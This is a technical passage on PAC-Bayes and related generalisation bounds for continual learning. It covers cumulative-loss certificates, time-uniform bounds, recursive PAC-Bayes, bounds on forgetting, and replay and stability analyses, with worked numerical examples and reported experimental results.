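Haddouche and Guedj ran experiments on two small classification datasets and two regression datasets. Gibbs updating from a Gaussian prior had a lower average loss than online gradient descent on the three datasets where they ran it, but updating from a Laplace prior always did worse. These results provide little evidence about (4) itself. They shuffled the examples, which removed any dependence on time, used losses that are unbounded unless capped, and plotted the losses rather than values of the bound.

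### From single examples to tasks

Suppose that each step now brings a task with m examples, drawn i.i.d. from a distribution D_t. This distribution can depend on the past in any way, including on the learner's own behaviour. Let er_t(h) be the expected loss on D_t, and êr_t(h) the training loss on the m examples. Only the Hoeffding step changes. An average of m independent examples varies less than a single example, so exp(λ²/8) becomes exp(λ²/(8m)). Dividing by T gives

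average er_t(Q_t) ≤ average êr_t(Q_t) + Σ_t KL(Q_t||P_t)/(λT) + λ/(8m) + log(1/δ)/(λT).  (5)

With P_t = Q_{t−1}, the divergences measure how far the model moves at each update. The left-hand side is the cumulative loss divided by T. Friedman and Meir study the same quantity in *PAC-Bayes bounds for cumulative loss in Continual Learning*. They point out that, with bounds of this form, the problem is easy when each task has many examples, and less data is needed when successive models are similar.

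Suppose there are 100 tasks with 1,000 examples each, the divergence is 5 per task, δ = 0.05, and the developer fixes λ = 200 in advance. The divergence term is 500/20,000 = 0.025, the term λ/(8m) is also 0.025, and the confidence term is 0.00015, so the total penalty is about 0.05. If the average training loss is also 0.05, the average expected loss is at most about 0.10. Every distribution can be a Gaussian approximation, and any harm this does to the bound appears in the training losses and divergences.

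The next table changes one quantity at a time. Its last column uses the λ that gives the smallest penalty in each case.

| Setting | Penalty with λ = 200 | Penalty with the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1,000 examples each, KL = 5 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 10,000 tasks | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 10,000 examples per task | 0.028 | 0.016 |
| KL = 0.5 per task | 0.028 | 0.016 |
| KL = 50 per task | 0.275 | 0.158 |

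Adding tasks barely tightens the bound unless it also reduces the average KL divergence. With the best λ, the penalty is √((average KL + log(1/δ)/T)/(2m)), where T affects only the confidence term. The learner can overfit each new task, and examples from earlier tasks limit this only by supplying a better prior.

The best λ depends on divergences that the developer doesn't know beforehand. A simple solution is to list 20 values, each twice the previous one, and replace δ by δ/20. At λ = 200, this replacement adds 0.00015 to the penalty. If the list covers the right range, one of its values comes within about 6% of the best result. With the Bayesian choice, λ = m = 1,000, the penalty would be 0.13 for the same divergences.

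Held-out data would give a smaller penalty. If the developer trains on 800 examples from each task and evaluates the result on the other 200, the trained distribution is fixed before those 200 are used, so the divergence terms drop out and the penalty falls to 0.009. With (5), however, the model can train on all 1,000 examples, and the learner can use the right-hand side as its training objective.

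### Which losses the average covers

Inequality (5) bounds the average expected loss of the first posterior on the first task, the second posterior on the second task, and so on. In the example, it limits the sum of these 100 losses to about 10. The losses could then be 0 on the first 90 tasks and 1 on the last ten, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the current model has a low loss even on the current task. It also doesn't limit the current model's loss on earlier tasks, because it includes each posterior's loss only on its own task.

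A separate bound can certify the current model on the current task. Given the past, P_100 is a fixed distribution and the sample for task 100 is fresh, so Catoni's bound applies to this task on its own. With λ = 200 and a divergence of 5, the penalty is 0.065, which is larger than 0.05 because the whole confidence term applies to a single task.

Inequality (5) does not bound the loss on the next task, because it assumes no connection between D_101 and the earlier distributions. D_101 could even reverse every label. A bound for the next task needs a further assumption. If the tasks were i.i.d. draws from one environment, for example, the test bound would apply with each task counted as a single observation. The average loss of P_1, …, P_100 on a new task, before any training on it, would then be at most 0.12 above their average loss on the tasks they were applied to. That guarantee would cover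 a model picked at random from the 100 saved versions, but the latest version could still be worse than the average.

### Checking the certificate after every task

So far, T has been fixed in advance. Developers of a continually updated model are more likely to compute the certificate after each task and act on it, perhaps by releasing the model once the value falls below 0.1. Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, point out that a fixed-time bound is not valid for this use. Such a bound fails with probability at most 5% at any single T, but it may fail at different times for different data. In the worst case, a bound checked 20 times is certain to fail at least once.

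A time-uniform bound holds at all times at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so it is valid at every stopping time, meaning any moment the developer chooses using only what has happened so far. Chugg and colleagues obtain such bounds by replacing Markov's inequality with Ville's inequality, which applies to non-negative supermartingales. A supermartingale is a sequence whose expected next value, given the past, is at most its current value. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 or below has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ.

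The running product M_1, M_2, … from the proof is a supermartingale of this kind, so inequality (5) holds for every T simultaneously, with the same λ and constants. In the example, the penalty is 0.065 after the first task and about 0.05 after the hundredth, and the developer can stop at any point in between.

For a single distribution scored on a growing sample, the drawback is that λ has to suit a range of sample sizes. Chugg and colleagues give a time-uniform form of Catoni's bound that requires choosing a target size n in advance. With n = 10,000, a divergence of 50 and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.051 at 10,000 examples, 0.13 at 2,500 and 0.032 at 40,000. Bounds designed for the latter two sizes would give 0.10 and 0.026. Making other inequalities time-uniform adds further looseness. Seeger's bound, for instance, becomes looser by up to a constant factor and a term that grows like log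 log t, which is only 2.6 after a million examples.

Chugg and colleagues also describe a 2023 paper in which Haddouche and Guedj used Ville's inequality to cover unbounded losses, the kind that Bayesian updating involves.

The same argument can give more weight to recent models. A new product started at each task covers only the tasks from that point onwards. With 100 possible starting points, replacing δ by δ/100 makes the bounds from all these products hold simultaneously, so the developer can choose the starting point in hindsight. In the example, the penalty is 0.052 for the average over the last 20 tasks, 0.058 for the last five and 0.088 for the last task alone.

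### Friedman and Meir's bounds on cumulative loss

Haddouche and Guedj's theorem allows every example to be chosen adversarially. Friedman and Meir consider this pessimistic for continual learning, where each task usually brings a batch of i.i.d. examples. Their *PAC-Bayes bounds for cumulative loss in Continual Learning*, presented at ICLR 2026, combines the online approach with time-uniform results like those of Chugg and colleagues. Its abstract describes the main result as the first general upper bound on learning plasticity, the ability to keep learning new tasks. The bound applies to any learning algorithm and any sequence of tasks. The paper also gives oracle bounds for Gibbs posteriors. Friedman and Meir (2026) treat forgetting separately in *Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning*.

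Details of the theorems and experiments come from a third-party summary, Papernotes' *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Cumulative Loss in Continual Learning*, so they are less certain than the abstract. According to this summary, Friedman and Meir begin with a bound like (5), but with λK²/m in place of λ/(8m) for losses between 0 and K. For a fixed λ, this term doesn't shrink as tasks accumulate. A second theorem for bounded losses has a penalty that shrinks as the number of tasks grows, provided m is much larger than √T. The summary gives m > √T/2 as the condition for the bound to converge to the true cumulative loss as both m and T grow.

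Some condition of this sort is unavoidable, because a penalty that vanished with T alone would be wrong. Suppose every label is a fair coin toss and there are two predictors, one always answering heads and the other always tails. Each task has ten examples, and the learner puts 99% of its weight on whichever predictor fits them better. Its average training loss is about 0.38, but its expected loss is 0.5 on every task. This gap of 0.12 is the same after a million tasks as after ten, while the average divergence between successive posteriors stays below 5.

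Papernotes concludes from the theorem, as a rule of thumb, that a model retrained daily for a year needs only a few dozen examples a day for a valid certificate. A valid certificate can still be loose. With 30 examples per task, the gap in the coin example is 0.07, and the penalty in (5) is about 0.29 when the divergence is 5 per task.

The experiments trained convolutional networks with either EWC or variational inference on sequences of 120 image-classification tasks, using five random seeds. Each task in permuted MNIST shuffles the digits' pixels differently, while each task in the split datasets contains only some of the classes. The table shows percentages from Papernotes, along with the difference between the bound and the measured error.

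| Dataset | Method | Average error | Bound | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | EWC | 1.0 | 10.6 | 9.6 |
| Permuted MNIST | Variational inference | 15.5 | 17.9 | 2.4 |
| Split MNIST | EWC | 0.9 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Split MNIST | Variational inference | 17.6 | 19.4 | 1.8 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | EWC | 34.4 | 47.9 | 13.5 |
| Split CIFAR-10 | Variational inference | 49.8 | 52.2 | 2.4 |

The bounds are closer to the measured errors for variational inference than for EWC, which Papernotes attributes to variational inference using the right-hand side of the bound as its training objective. EWC still has lower errors and lower bounds on all three datasets, so it gives the better certificate here even though its bounds are looser. On split CIFAR-10, variational inference has an error of almost 50%, and Papernotes counts its bound as vacuous. The small gap between that error and its bound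 isn't evidence of good performance, because a model that hardly moves from its prior incurs almost no penalty but also learns almost nothing.

A harder test used ImageNet, split into tasks on which random guessing has an error of about 98%. EWC had an average error of 33.5% and a bound of 40.1%, and plain gradient descent had 34.8% and 41.4%. Replay, which retrains on stored examples from old tasks, had 55.7% and 62.5%, although it forgot the least. All three bounds are far from vacuous, so it is feasible to certify cumulative loss for networks of this kind.

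The certificates also improved along the sequence. Papernotes reports that the divergences between successive posteriors fell over time, as expected if each posterior was a better starting point than the last. For variational inference on permuted MNIST, it lists an error of 4.7% and a bound of 6.8% at task 120, both well below the averages in the table. If the 6.8% refers to task 120 alone, a theorem about cumulative loss doesn't certify it. The final model would need its own single-task bound, with the full confidence term and only the examples from task 120 as evidence.

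## Does confidence gained from earlier data carry over to later bounds?

In inequality (5), every task adds evidence about the average loss along the chain, but much less about the latest posterior. Suppose a developer builds a prior from 50,000 examples and updates it on a final batch of 1,000 from the same distribution. The prior is predictable, so an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound on the resulting posterior is valid, but its sample size is only 1,000. With a divergence of 20 and δ = 0.05, the penalty in (1) is 0.13, compared with 0.02 if all 51,000 examples counted. A prior built from 50 examples would give the same 0.13 at the same divergence, because the bound has no term for how much data was used to build the prior.

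The developer could return to the original data-free prior, and the bound could then use all 51,000 examples. This requires keeping the old examples, and the divergence from that prior is usually much larger. At a divergence of 5,000, the penalty is 0.22.

Seldin describes chained updating under ordinary bounds as a leaky pipeline, since each replacement of the prior loses the confidence gained so far. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a fix. Previously, the standard technique was to build a prior on one part of the data and compute the bound on the rest. In 2019, Mhammedi and colleagues improved on this by also training a reference predictor on the first part and bounding how much worse the posterior was than the reference. Neither method uses the first part as evidence for the bound. Cross-bounding, which *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote*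 (2026) adopts from the same 2019 work, avoids this by building a predictor on each half of the data and evaluating it on the other. It needs both halves at the start, so it doesn't suit chained updating.

### The recursive decomposition

Split an i.i.d. sample into batches S_1, …, S_T. Let Q_0 be a prior that depends on no data, and let Q_t be the posterior after batch t, which may depend only on S_1, …, S_t. Each Q_t is also the prior for the next batch. Let γ_t be a number between 0 and 1, chosen before looking at S_t. Then

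er(Q_t) = [er(Q_t) − γ_t er(Q_{t−1})] + γ_t er(Q_{t−1}).  (6)

This is an identity, since it subtracts and adds the same quantity. The bracket is the excess loss, the amount by which the new posterior's expected loss exceeds a scaled-down version of the old one's. The last term is the old posterior's expected loss multiplied by γ_t, and we can apply the identity to it again. If E_t is an upper bound on the excess loss and B_{t−1} an upper bound on er(Q_{t−1}), then

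B_t = E_t + γ_t B_{t−1}  (7)

is an upper bound on er(Q_t). The recursion starts from B_1, an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound on Q_1 with Q_0 as the prior.

Confidence carries over because later data can count towards earlier bounds. Q_1 depends only on S_1, but its prior Q_0 is independent of the whole sample, so B_1 can use all T batches. Likewise, Q_{t−1} is independent of S_t, …, S_T, so E_t can use all of those batches. The last batch therefore contributes to every bound in the recursion. The developer can do this without storing old examples, by running the saved earlier posteriors on each new batch and adding the results to running totals.

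The recursion combines T separate bounds, so Wu and colleagues give each a failure probability of δ/T. With δ = 0.05 and four stages, each bound may fail with probability 0.0125. Dividing δ by four adds log 4, about 1.4, to the numerator of each penalty, which has the same effect as a small increase in the divergence.

Setting γ_t = 0 makes (7) an ordinary bound on Q_t that doesn't use the earlier bounds, while setting γ_t = 1 carries over the whole previous bound, including its looseness. The developer can't tune γ_t on S_t, because that would bias the estimate of the excess loss, but they can choose it from a list of values fixed beforehand, as with λ in (5).

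### Bounding a difference between losses

The excess loss is useful only if it is easier to estimate than the loss itself. Suppose γ = 1 and both predictors are fixed, and the new one corrects 1% of the old one's answers but gets wrong another 1% that the old one got right. The difference between their losses is zero on the other 98% of examples, so its average varies little from sample to sample. Hoeffding's inequality depends only on the range of possible values, which is now −1 to 1, twice as wide as for a single loss. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it bounds the error in the estimated difference by 0.024, compared with 0.012 for a single loss. An inequality that uses the small variance gives a bound of about 0.005.

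Wu and colleagues use one called PAC-Bayes-split-kl. With a loss of 0 or 1, the excess loss on one example has four possible values.

| New predictor | Old predictor | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | −γ |
| Right | Right | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 − γ |
| Wrong | Right | 1 |

Each value equals −γ plus at most three steps. The first step, of height γ, is included if the value is at least 0. The second, of height 1 − γ, is included if the value is at least 1 − γ, and the third, of height γ, if it is 1. Whether a step is included is a yes-or-no event, for which Seeger's inequality is tight. Wu and colleagues apply that inequality to the frequency of each event, give each a third of the stage's failure probability, and add the three bounds, weighted by the step heights. *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* (2022) used an earlier version with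 only two parts, which is tight for variables with three values but not necessarily for those with four.

How much confidence carries over depends on how often the old and new predictors make different mistakes. The table shows the bound on the new posterior if the final batch of 1,000 examples is the third stage of a recursion. Here, the second stage gave B_2 = 0.23, both posteriors have a loss of 0.20, and the new posterior has a divergence of 20 from the old one.

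| Per 1,000 examples | Ordinary bound, last batch only | Recursion, γ = 0.5 | Recursion, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mistakes corrected, 5 new ones | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 50 mistakes corrected, 50 new ones | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

The recursion helps in the first row and hurts in the second. Widely spread posteriors tend to fall into the second case, because two predictors drawn from them can disagree often even if the update changed little. The new bound does not fall below 0.23, the old posterior's certificate, in either row. The developer has too few new examples to show that the update was harmless, let alone helpful.

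### A four-stage example

Suppose γ = 0.5 throughout, the first bound is a poor 0.60, and the bound on the excess loss is 0.10 at each later stage.

| Stage | Bound on excess loss | Half of previous bound | Bound on current posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

By stage 4, the first bound's contribution has been halved three times, to 0.075. If the first bound had been 0.80 instead, the final bound would be only 0.025 higher. The halving helps because the divergence is usually largest at the start, when the prior is poor.

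With γ = 0.5, the bound improves only while the excess term is less than half of the previous bound. If the excess term stays at 0.10, the bound can't fall below 0.20, however many stages follow. Looseness in the excess terms also accumulates. The latest stage's looseness counts in full, the previous stage's counts by half, and so on, so the total can be up to twice the looseness of a single stage.

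### Image-classification experiments

Wu and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in ten categories. Each dataset has 60,000 training images. The experiments used γ = 0.5 and two, four, six or eight stages. The last batch always had 30,000 images. With more than two stages, the batch before it had 15,000, and so on back to the smallest batches, so the early stages could use few examples to move a poor prior to a better region. The table gives averages over five repetitions, and the bounds hold with probability at least 0.965.

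| Method | MNIST test error | MNIST bound | Fashion-MNIST test error | Fashion-MNIST bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-free prior | 0.335 | 0.457 | 0.384 | 0.464 |
| Prior from half the data | 0.371 | 0.408 | 0.413 | 0.440 |
| Same, with a reference predictor | 0.151 | 0.192 | 0.285 | 0.342 |
| Recursive, 2 stages | 0.139 | 0.321 | 0.266 | 0.404 |
| Recursive, 4 stages | 0.109 | 0.203 | 0.213 | 0.293 |
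| Recursive, 6 stages | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.198 | 0.255 |
| Recursive, 8 stages | 0.097 | 0.158 | 0.192 | 0.242 |

With two stages, the recursion has a lower test error than the reference-predictor method but a much looser bound. With eight stages, it has the lowest test error and the tightest bound on both datasets. In the eight-stage MNIST run, the bound falls at every stage, from 0.612 to 0.158, and the first bound contributes only 0.005 to the final value. The divergence between successive posteriors falls from about 1,800 at the second stage to about 18 at the last.

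These results support the training procedure more than the recursive certificate. The comparison leaves out the ordinary bound on the recursion's own final posterior, which we can estimate from the published figures. On MNIST, the eighth posterior has an error of about 0.10 on the last 30,000 images. With the seventh posterior as the prior, Seeger's bound on those images alone is about 0.12, below the recursive bound of 0.158. On Fashion-MNIST, Seeger's bound is about 0.21 and the recursive bound is 0.242. The last batch contains half of all the data, so an ordinary bound loses little by ignoring the rest, while the recursion adds looseness at every stage.

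The bounds are also far from the best available for MNIST. For the reference-predictor baseline, Wu and colleagues trained a conventional network on half of the images. Its error on the other half was 0.026, and its certificate was 0.029. On Fashion-MNIST, the baseline's certificate was 0.145. A developer who can hold back half of the data would therefore get a tighter bound from a simple held-out test.

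The recursion helps more when data are scarce. Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, applied it to five simulated walking and running robots. They trained each control policy, froze it, and ran it for 100 episodes. They then trained a series of networks to predict the policy's discounted return (its total reward, with later rewards counting for less) and used the recursion to bound the prediction error. On a simulated humanoid, a six-stage recursion gave a bound about as tight as the non-recursive bounds did with twice as much data. The certificate covers only the accuracy of the predicted return, so a policy that consistently makes the robot fall could still have a good certificate.

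The theorem assumes an i.i.d. sample, but successive measurements from one episode are correlated. Tasdighi and colleagues thinned the data to reduce the correlation, though thinning doesn't guarantee independence. They did not certify policies that are still learning, and left that to future work.

### What breaks the recursion

Every batch must come from the same distribution, because the loss subtracted in (6) must be the same as the loss added back. Suppose the task changes before the fourth batch. The third posterior has an expected loss of 0.05 on the old task, with a bound of 0.08, but a loss of 0.15 on the new one. The fourth posterior has a loss of 0.10 on the new task. With γ = 0.5, its excess loss is 0.10 − 0.075 = 0.025, for which the new data might give a bound of 0.035. Adding half of the old bound gives 0.075, which is below the true loss of 0.10 because the calculation subtracted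 half of 0.15 but added back half of 0.08.

The developer can fix this by measuring the third posterior's loss again on the new task. This held-out test has no divergence term, but its sample is only the new batch. Confidence from the old task then contributes nothing, and the old data can help only by supplying a better prior.

Even when the distribution stays the same, the developer must evaluate each posterior on batches that its prior does not depend on. For example, E_3 can use S_3 and later batches, but not S_2, because the prior Q_2 depends on S_2. In a deployed system, the batch sizes also depend on when data arrive, and the last batch may be small. Wu and colleagues list this sequential setting as a topic for future research.

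As with (5), each stage may use an approximate posterior. Wu and colleagues used independent Gaussians over the network weights, trained with a smooth substitute for the classification loss and a simpler bound. They then evaluated the certificate with the true 0–1 loss. They couldn't compute the exact average over the Gaussians, so they drew one network per image and allowed for the sampling error with an extra failure probability of 0.01. The bound remains valid as long as each stage subtracts the loss of the same posterior that was bounded at the previous stage. If a developer certifies a posterior and then compresses it before the next update, they must either bound the compressed version too or keep the original as the reference.

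## Can a bound limit how much is forgotten about earlier tasks?

A certificate for one posterior doesn't carry over to the posteriors that replace it. Suppose a spam filter learns the preferences of ten users in turn, and right after learning the first user's, it has a certificate of 0.08 for that user's mail. Nine users later, the filter is a different distribution over predictors, and the 0.08 doesn't apply to it. Inequality (5) covers each posterior only on its own task, so it doesn't help either.

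Friedman and Meir use two quantities to describe what happens to earlier tasks. The backward transfer loss on task i is the expected loss of the latest posterior on that task, er_i(Q_T). Forgetting on test data is the rise in that loss since the learner finished the task, er_i(Q_T) − er_i(Q_i). If the filter's expected loss on the first user's mail rises from 0.05 to 0.30, the backward transfer loss is 0.30 and forgetting is 0.25. Forgetting is negative when learning later tasks lowers the loss on task i. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) had already proposed judging continual learners by knowledge transfer between tasks as well as accuracy.

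### A bound for two tasks

With two tasks, Friedman and Meir bound the backward transfer loss using the loss on the new task, the divergence between the two posteriors, and a term for the disagreement between the tasks. In the notation used so far, such a bound is

er_1(Q_2) ≤ êr_2(Q_2) + KL(Q_2||Q_1)/λ + (1/λ) log(average of exp(λ[er_1(h) − êr_2(h)]) under Q_1).  (8)

This is the change-of-measure inequality from the proof of McAllester's bound, with φ(h) = λ[er_1(h) − êr_2(h)] and the old posterior Q_1 as the reference distribution. It has no failure probability, so it holds for every data set, every λ > 0 and every way of choosing Q_2. Subtracting er_1(Q_1) from both sides gives a bound on forgetting.

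The bound includes the training loss êr_2(Q_2) because low loss on the new task is evidence of low loss on the old one if the tasks are similar. The last term corrects for differences between the tasks. For each predictor h, it takes the difference between the expected loss on the old task and the training loss on the new one, then averages the exponential of that difference over predictors drawn from Q_1.

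If no predictor under Q_1 does more than 0.02 worse on the old task than on the new one, the disagreement term is at most 0.02. The learner can then take λ = 1,000, so a divergence of 18 adds only 0.018. With a training loss of 0.05 on the new task, the loss on the old task is at most about 0.09.

When some predictors do much worse on the old task, a large λ makes the disagreement term depend mostly on the worst of them. For example, at λ = 200, a predictor with 5% of the weight under Q_1 and a difference of 1 raises the term to at least 0.985. A smaller λ reduces the influence of such predictors but increases the divergence penalty.

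### Why a small divergence is not enough

Suppose a learner has only two predictors, A and B. A is always right on the first task and always wrong on the second, and B is the reverse. After the first task, the posterior puts 95% of its weight on A and 5% on B, so its expected loss on that task is 0.05. After the second task, the learner puts all its weight on B. The loss on the second task is now 0, and the loss on the first has risen from 0.05 to 1.

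The divergence for this update is log 20, or about 3.0, which adds a penalty of only about 0.04 in inequality (5) with 1,000 examples per task. The penalty is small because it limits overfitting to the new sample, which becomes less likely with more examples, but more examples of the new task don't make forgetting less likely. Inequality (8) gives the right answer of 1 here, but the disagreement term contributes 0.985 of it when λ = 200.

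A small enough divergence does limit forgetting without any information about how the tasks are related. Taking φ(h) = λ er_1(h) in the change-of-measure inequality gives, for a loss between 0 and 1,

er_1(Q_2) ≤ (1/λ) × [ KL(Q_2||Q_1) + log(1 + (exp(λ) − 1) × er_1(Q_1)) ].  (9)

The learner can replace er_1(Q_1) with its old certificate and choose the best λ afterwards. The table assumes an old loss of 0.05 and compares this limit with the overfitting penalty for 1,000 new examples.

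| Divergence from old posterior | Highest possible loss on old task | Penalty for overfitting the new task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.039 |

The example with predictors A and B reaches the limit in the last row. Neural networks usually move much further than this. In Wu and colleagues' eight-stage run on MNIST, even the smallest divergence between successive posteriors was about 18, which is large enough to make (9) vacuous.

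Small steps can also add up to a large divergence. If a Gaussian of fixed width moves the same distance in the same direction at each update, its divergence from the starting point grows with the square of the number of updates. Ten updates with a divergence of 0.02 each then give a total divergence of 2, and the highest possible loss on the first task is 0.82. If each update instead moves in a new perpendicular direction, the total divergence is 0.2 and the highest possible loss is 0.24.

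### The missing data

The disagreement term in (8) contains er_1(h), the expected loss of predictor h on the old task. A learner that has discarded the old data usually can't estimate this loss. The old certificate limits only the average of er_1(h) under Q_1, and the new posterior may concentrate on predictors whose old-task loss is far from that average.

The two-predictor example shows that no better formula can avoid this. Suppose the learner has kept Q_1, a certificate of 0.08 and all the data from the second task. Predictor B could be wrong on every old example or right on every one. Q_1 has an expected loss of 0.05 in the first case and 0 in the second, and both are consistent with the certificate. The learner has kept the same information in both cases, but the loss on the old task after the update is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Any valid bound computed from this information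 must therefore be 1.

An exact Gibbs posterior is an exception, because a learner that knows the prior and λ can recover the old training losses from the weights, up to a shared constant. With λ = 200 and equal prior weights, B's weight after the first task would be about exp(−200) instead of 5%. Moving to B would then have a divergence of about 200, so the update would no longer look small. A Gaussian approximation to this posterior may give B far more weight, and the learner can't recover the old losses from it.

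Before discarding the old examples, a learner could also draw a thousand networks from Q_1, record each one's random seed and old-task loss, and later run the same networks on the new task. This would need little storage, but the sample would probably miss the networks that are likely under Q_2. If Q_2 is Q_1 restricted to some region, a divergence of 18 means the region had probability exp(−18) under Q_1, about one in 66 million. An average over the thousand draws could therefore make the disagreement term look small when it is close to 1.

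### Experiments with old test sets

In a 2024 preprint, Friedman and Meir compare variational inference with a maximum-likelihood baseline, which fits a single setting of the weights. They also compare the measured forgetting with the bound, computing the disagreement term on the old tasks' test sets in place of the discarded training data. The measured forgetting was mostly negative, meaning that learning later tasks usually improved performance on earlier ones.

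The version that Friedman and Meir published at the Conference on Lifelong Learning Agents restricts the data-dependent bounds to exemplar-free methods, which store no old examples. It reports tight and practical bounds on several problems and algorithms, and gives oracle bounds for Gibbs posteriors. It also uses noise to estimate bounds for deterministic networks. A method like EWC needs a step like this because the divergence between two different single settings of the weights is infinite. Adding Gaussian noise to the weights makes the divergence finite, but the resulting bound applies to the noisy network, which may perform worse than the original.

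These experiments are evidence that a bound like (8) can be tight when the disagreement between tasks is known, but they don't show that a learner without old data can compute the bound. Anyone who has the old test sets can run the latest model on them and measure the backward transfer loss directly. With 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, the expected loss exceeds the measured loss by at most 0.012, regardless of the divergence. The experiments are also a mild test because forgetting was mostly negative, and a bound matters most when tasks conflict.

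The bound may still be useful for training, because the learner can minimise its first two terms as an objective without old data. The preprint reports that an algorithm based on the bounds improved transfer. However, those two terms don't show how much the learner has forgotten.

### Bounds for replay

Wen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning*, bound the gap between training loss and expected loss for replay methods, which train on a small buffer of old examples alongside the new data. The buffer holds l examples from each of k earlier tasks, and the current task has n examples. If W is the trained model's weights, the average gap is at most

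√[ 2σ² × I(W; buffer and current data) / (kl + n) ],

averaged over random choices of buffer. The constant σ describes how widely the loss varies, and is at most 1/2 for a loss between 0 and 1. The mutual information I measures how much the weights depend on the data. It plays the role that the divergence has in PAC-Bayes, and equals the average divergence of the trained distribution from the best prior that doesn't depend on the data.

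The formula gives a gap of about 0.046 when there are nine earlier tasks with 20 stored examples each, the current task has 1,000 examples, and the mutual information is 5. Mutual information is hard to estimate for a large network, so Wen and colleagues also prove versions that use the information in the losses instead of the weights. They report that their bounds follow the true generalisation error closely in experiments.

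The example also shows a problem with the theorem. Wen and colleagues weight every training example equally in the training loss, which puts about 85% of the weight on the current task. They state that this loss, averaged over random buffers, equals the average loss over all tasks' data, but this is true only if the buffer is as large as all the old data. If a predictor is fixed in advance and is always right on the current task but wrong half the time on the other nine, the mutual information is zero, so the bound on the gap is zero. But the weighted training loss is about 0.08, and the average expected loss over the ten tasks is 0.45.

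Weighting the examples so that each task counts equally would correct this. The 1,180 examples would then be worth about 220 equally weighted ones, because most of the evidence about old tasks comes from only 180 examples. The gap would increase from 0.046 to about 0.11.

Wen and colleagues also assume that the random choice of stored examples is independent of the weights. This isn't generally true in replay, where the learner trains on the stored examples. They show that their bound is smallest when the buffer holds a single example, and take this as support for storing a limited number of examples rather than all of them. But a smaller bound on the gap doesn't imply a lower loss, since the training loss on old tasks could be high. The theorem also bounds an average over all tasks and possible data sets, so it wouldn't show that one run had forgotten one task completely.

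### Bounds from algorithmic stability

A learning algorithm is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the model it produces. Stable algorithms can't overfit much, because no single example has much influence. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, use this idea to bound forgetting under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using one randomly chosen example at a time. They split forgetting on task i into three parts:

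- the final model's expected loss on task i minus its training loss on task i,
- the rise in training loss on task i since the learner finished it,
- the training loss on task i just after learning it minus the expected loss at that time.

Stability limits the first and last of these. For a convex loss and a constant learning rate c, each is at most 2cL²N/n, where N is the number of updates per task, n is the number of examples per task and L is the most the loss can change per unit of movement in the weights. The rise in training loss is at most a curvature term, (βc²L²/2) × N × (number of later tasks), minus a measure of gradient alignment. The constant β limits how quickly the gradient changes. The alignment is positive when updates for later tasks also tend to reduce the loss on task i, and negative when they tend to increase it.

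With L = β = 1, c = 0.01, 1,000 updates and 1,000 examples per task, each stability term is at most 0.02, but the curvature term is 0.5 after ten later tasks. Unless the alignment is strongly positive, the bound on forgetting is loose even when the model generalises well. The developer also needs gradients on the old training data to compute the alignment, so this bound has the same missing-data problem as (8).

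A falling learning rate makes the bounds much smaller. If the rate falls within each task and resets at the start of the next, the curvature term no longer grows with the number of updates per task. If the rate keeps falling across tasks, this term shrinks as the number of updates grows, but the learner is less able to learn later tasks. With a rate of c/t at update t and 1,000 updates per task, the learning rates during task 10 add up to about a seventieth of their total during task 1.

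The results for non-convex losses, the usual case for neural networks, are weaker. With L = β = 1, c = 0.1, and 1,000 updates and 1,000 examples per task, the bound on the final generalisation gap under a resetting rate becomes N/n = 1 after eleven later tasks, which is vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1.

Zheng and colleagues don't assume a particular architecture, but they assume that the loss is smooth, which excludes the 0–1 loss, and that the data sets for different tasks are independent. A spammer who adapts to the current filter would violate independence. Their guarantee is also an average over data sets and the randomness of training, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound holds with high probability for the developer's own run. An average forgetting of 0.05 could mean that one run in twenty forgets everything.

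Earlier analyses obtained more explicit results by restricting the model or the tasks. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar, 2025) studies networks with one hidden layer and quadratic activations, on tasks made of Gaussian clusters with perpendicular means. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2026) studies linear models and assumes that one setting of the weights can fit every task. That assumption rules out conflicts like the one between predictors A and B, where any learner that does well on the new task must forget the old one.

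### Keeping held-out examples

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by keeping some examples from each task that the model never trains on. The loss of the current model on v held-out examples is an unbiased estimate of its expected loss on that task. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

er_i(Q_T) ≤ held-out loss + √[ log(1/δ) / (2v) ].  (10)

The bound has no divergence or disagreement term. It requires the held-out examples to be i.i.d. draws from the old task's distribution and independent of the model, but it holds regardless of how the tasks are related, how large the model is or how good any approximation was. With δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.087 for 200 examples and 0.039 for 1,000.

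The number of held-out examples that must be stored depends on whether the developer wants a guarantee for each old task or only for their average. With 100 tasks and 200 held-out examples from each, replacing δ by δ/100 gives a bound that holds for every task at once, with a penalty of 0.14. A bound on the average loss over the 100 tasks can use all 20,000 examples together, which reduces the penalty to 0.009. However, the average can stay low even if the model has completely forgotten one task, since that task raises it by at most 0.01.

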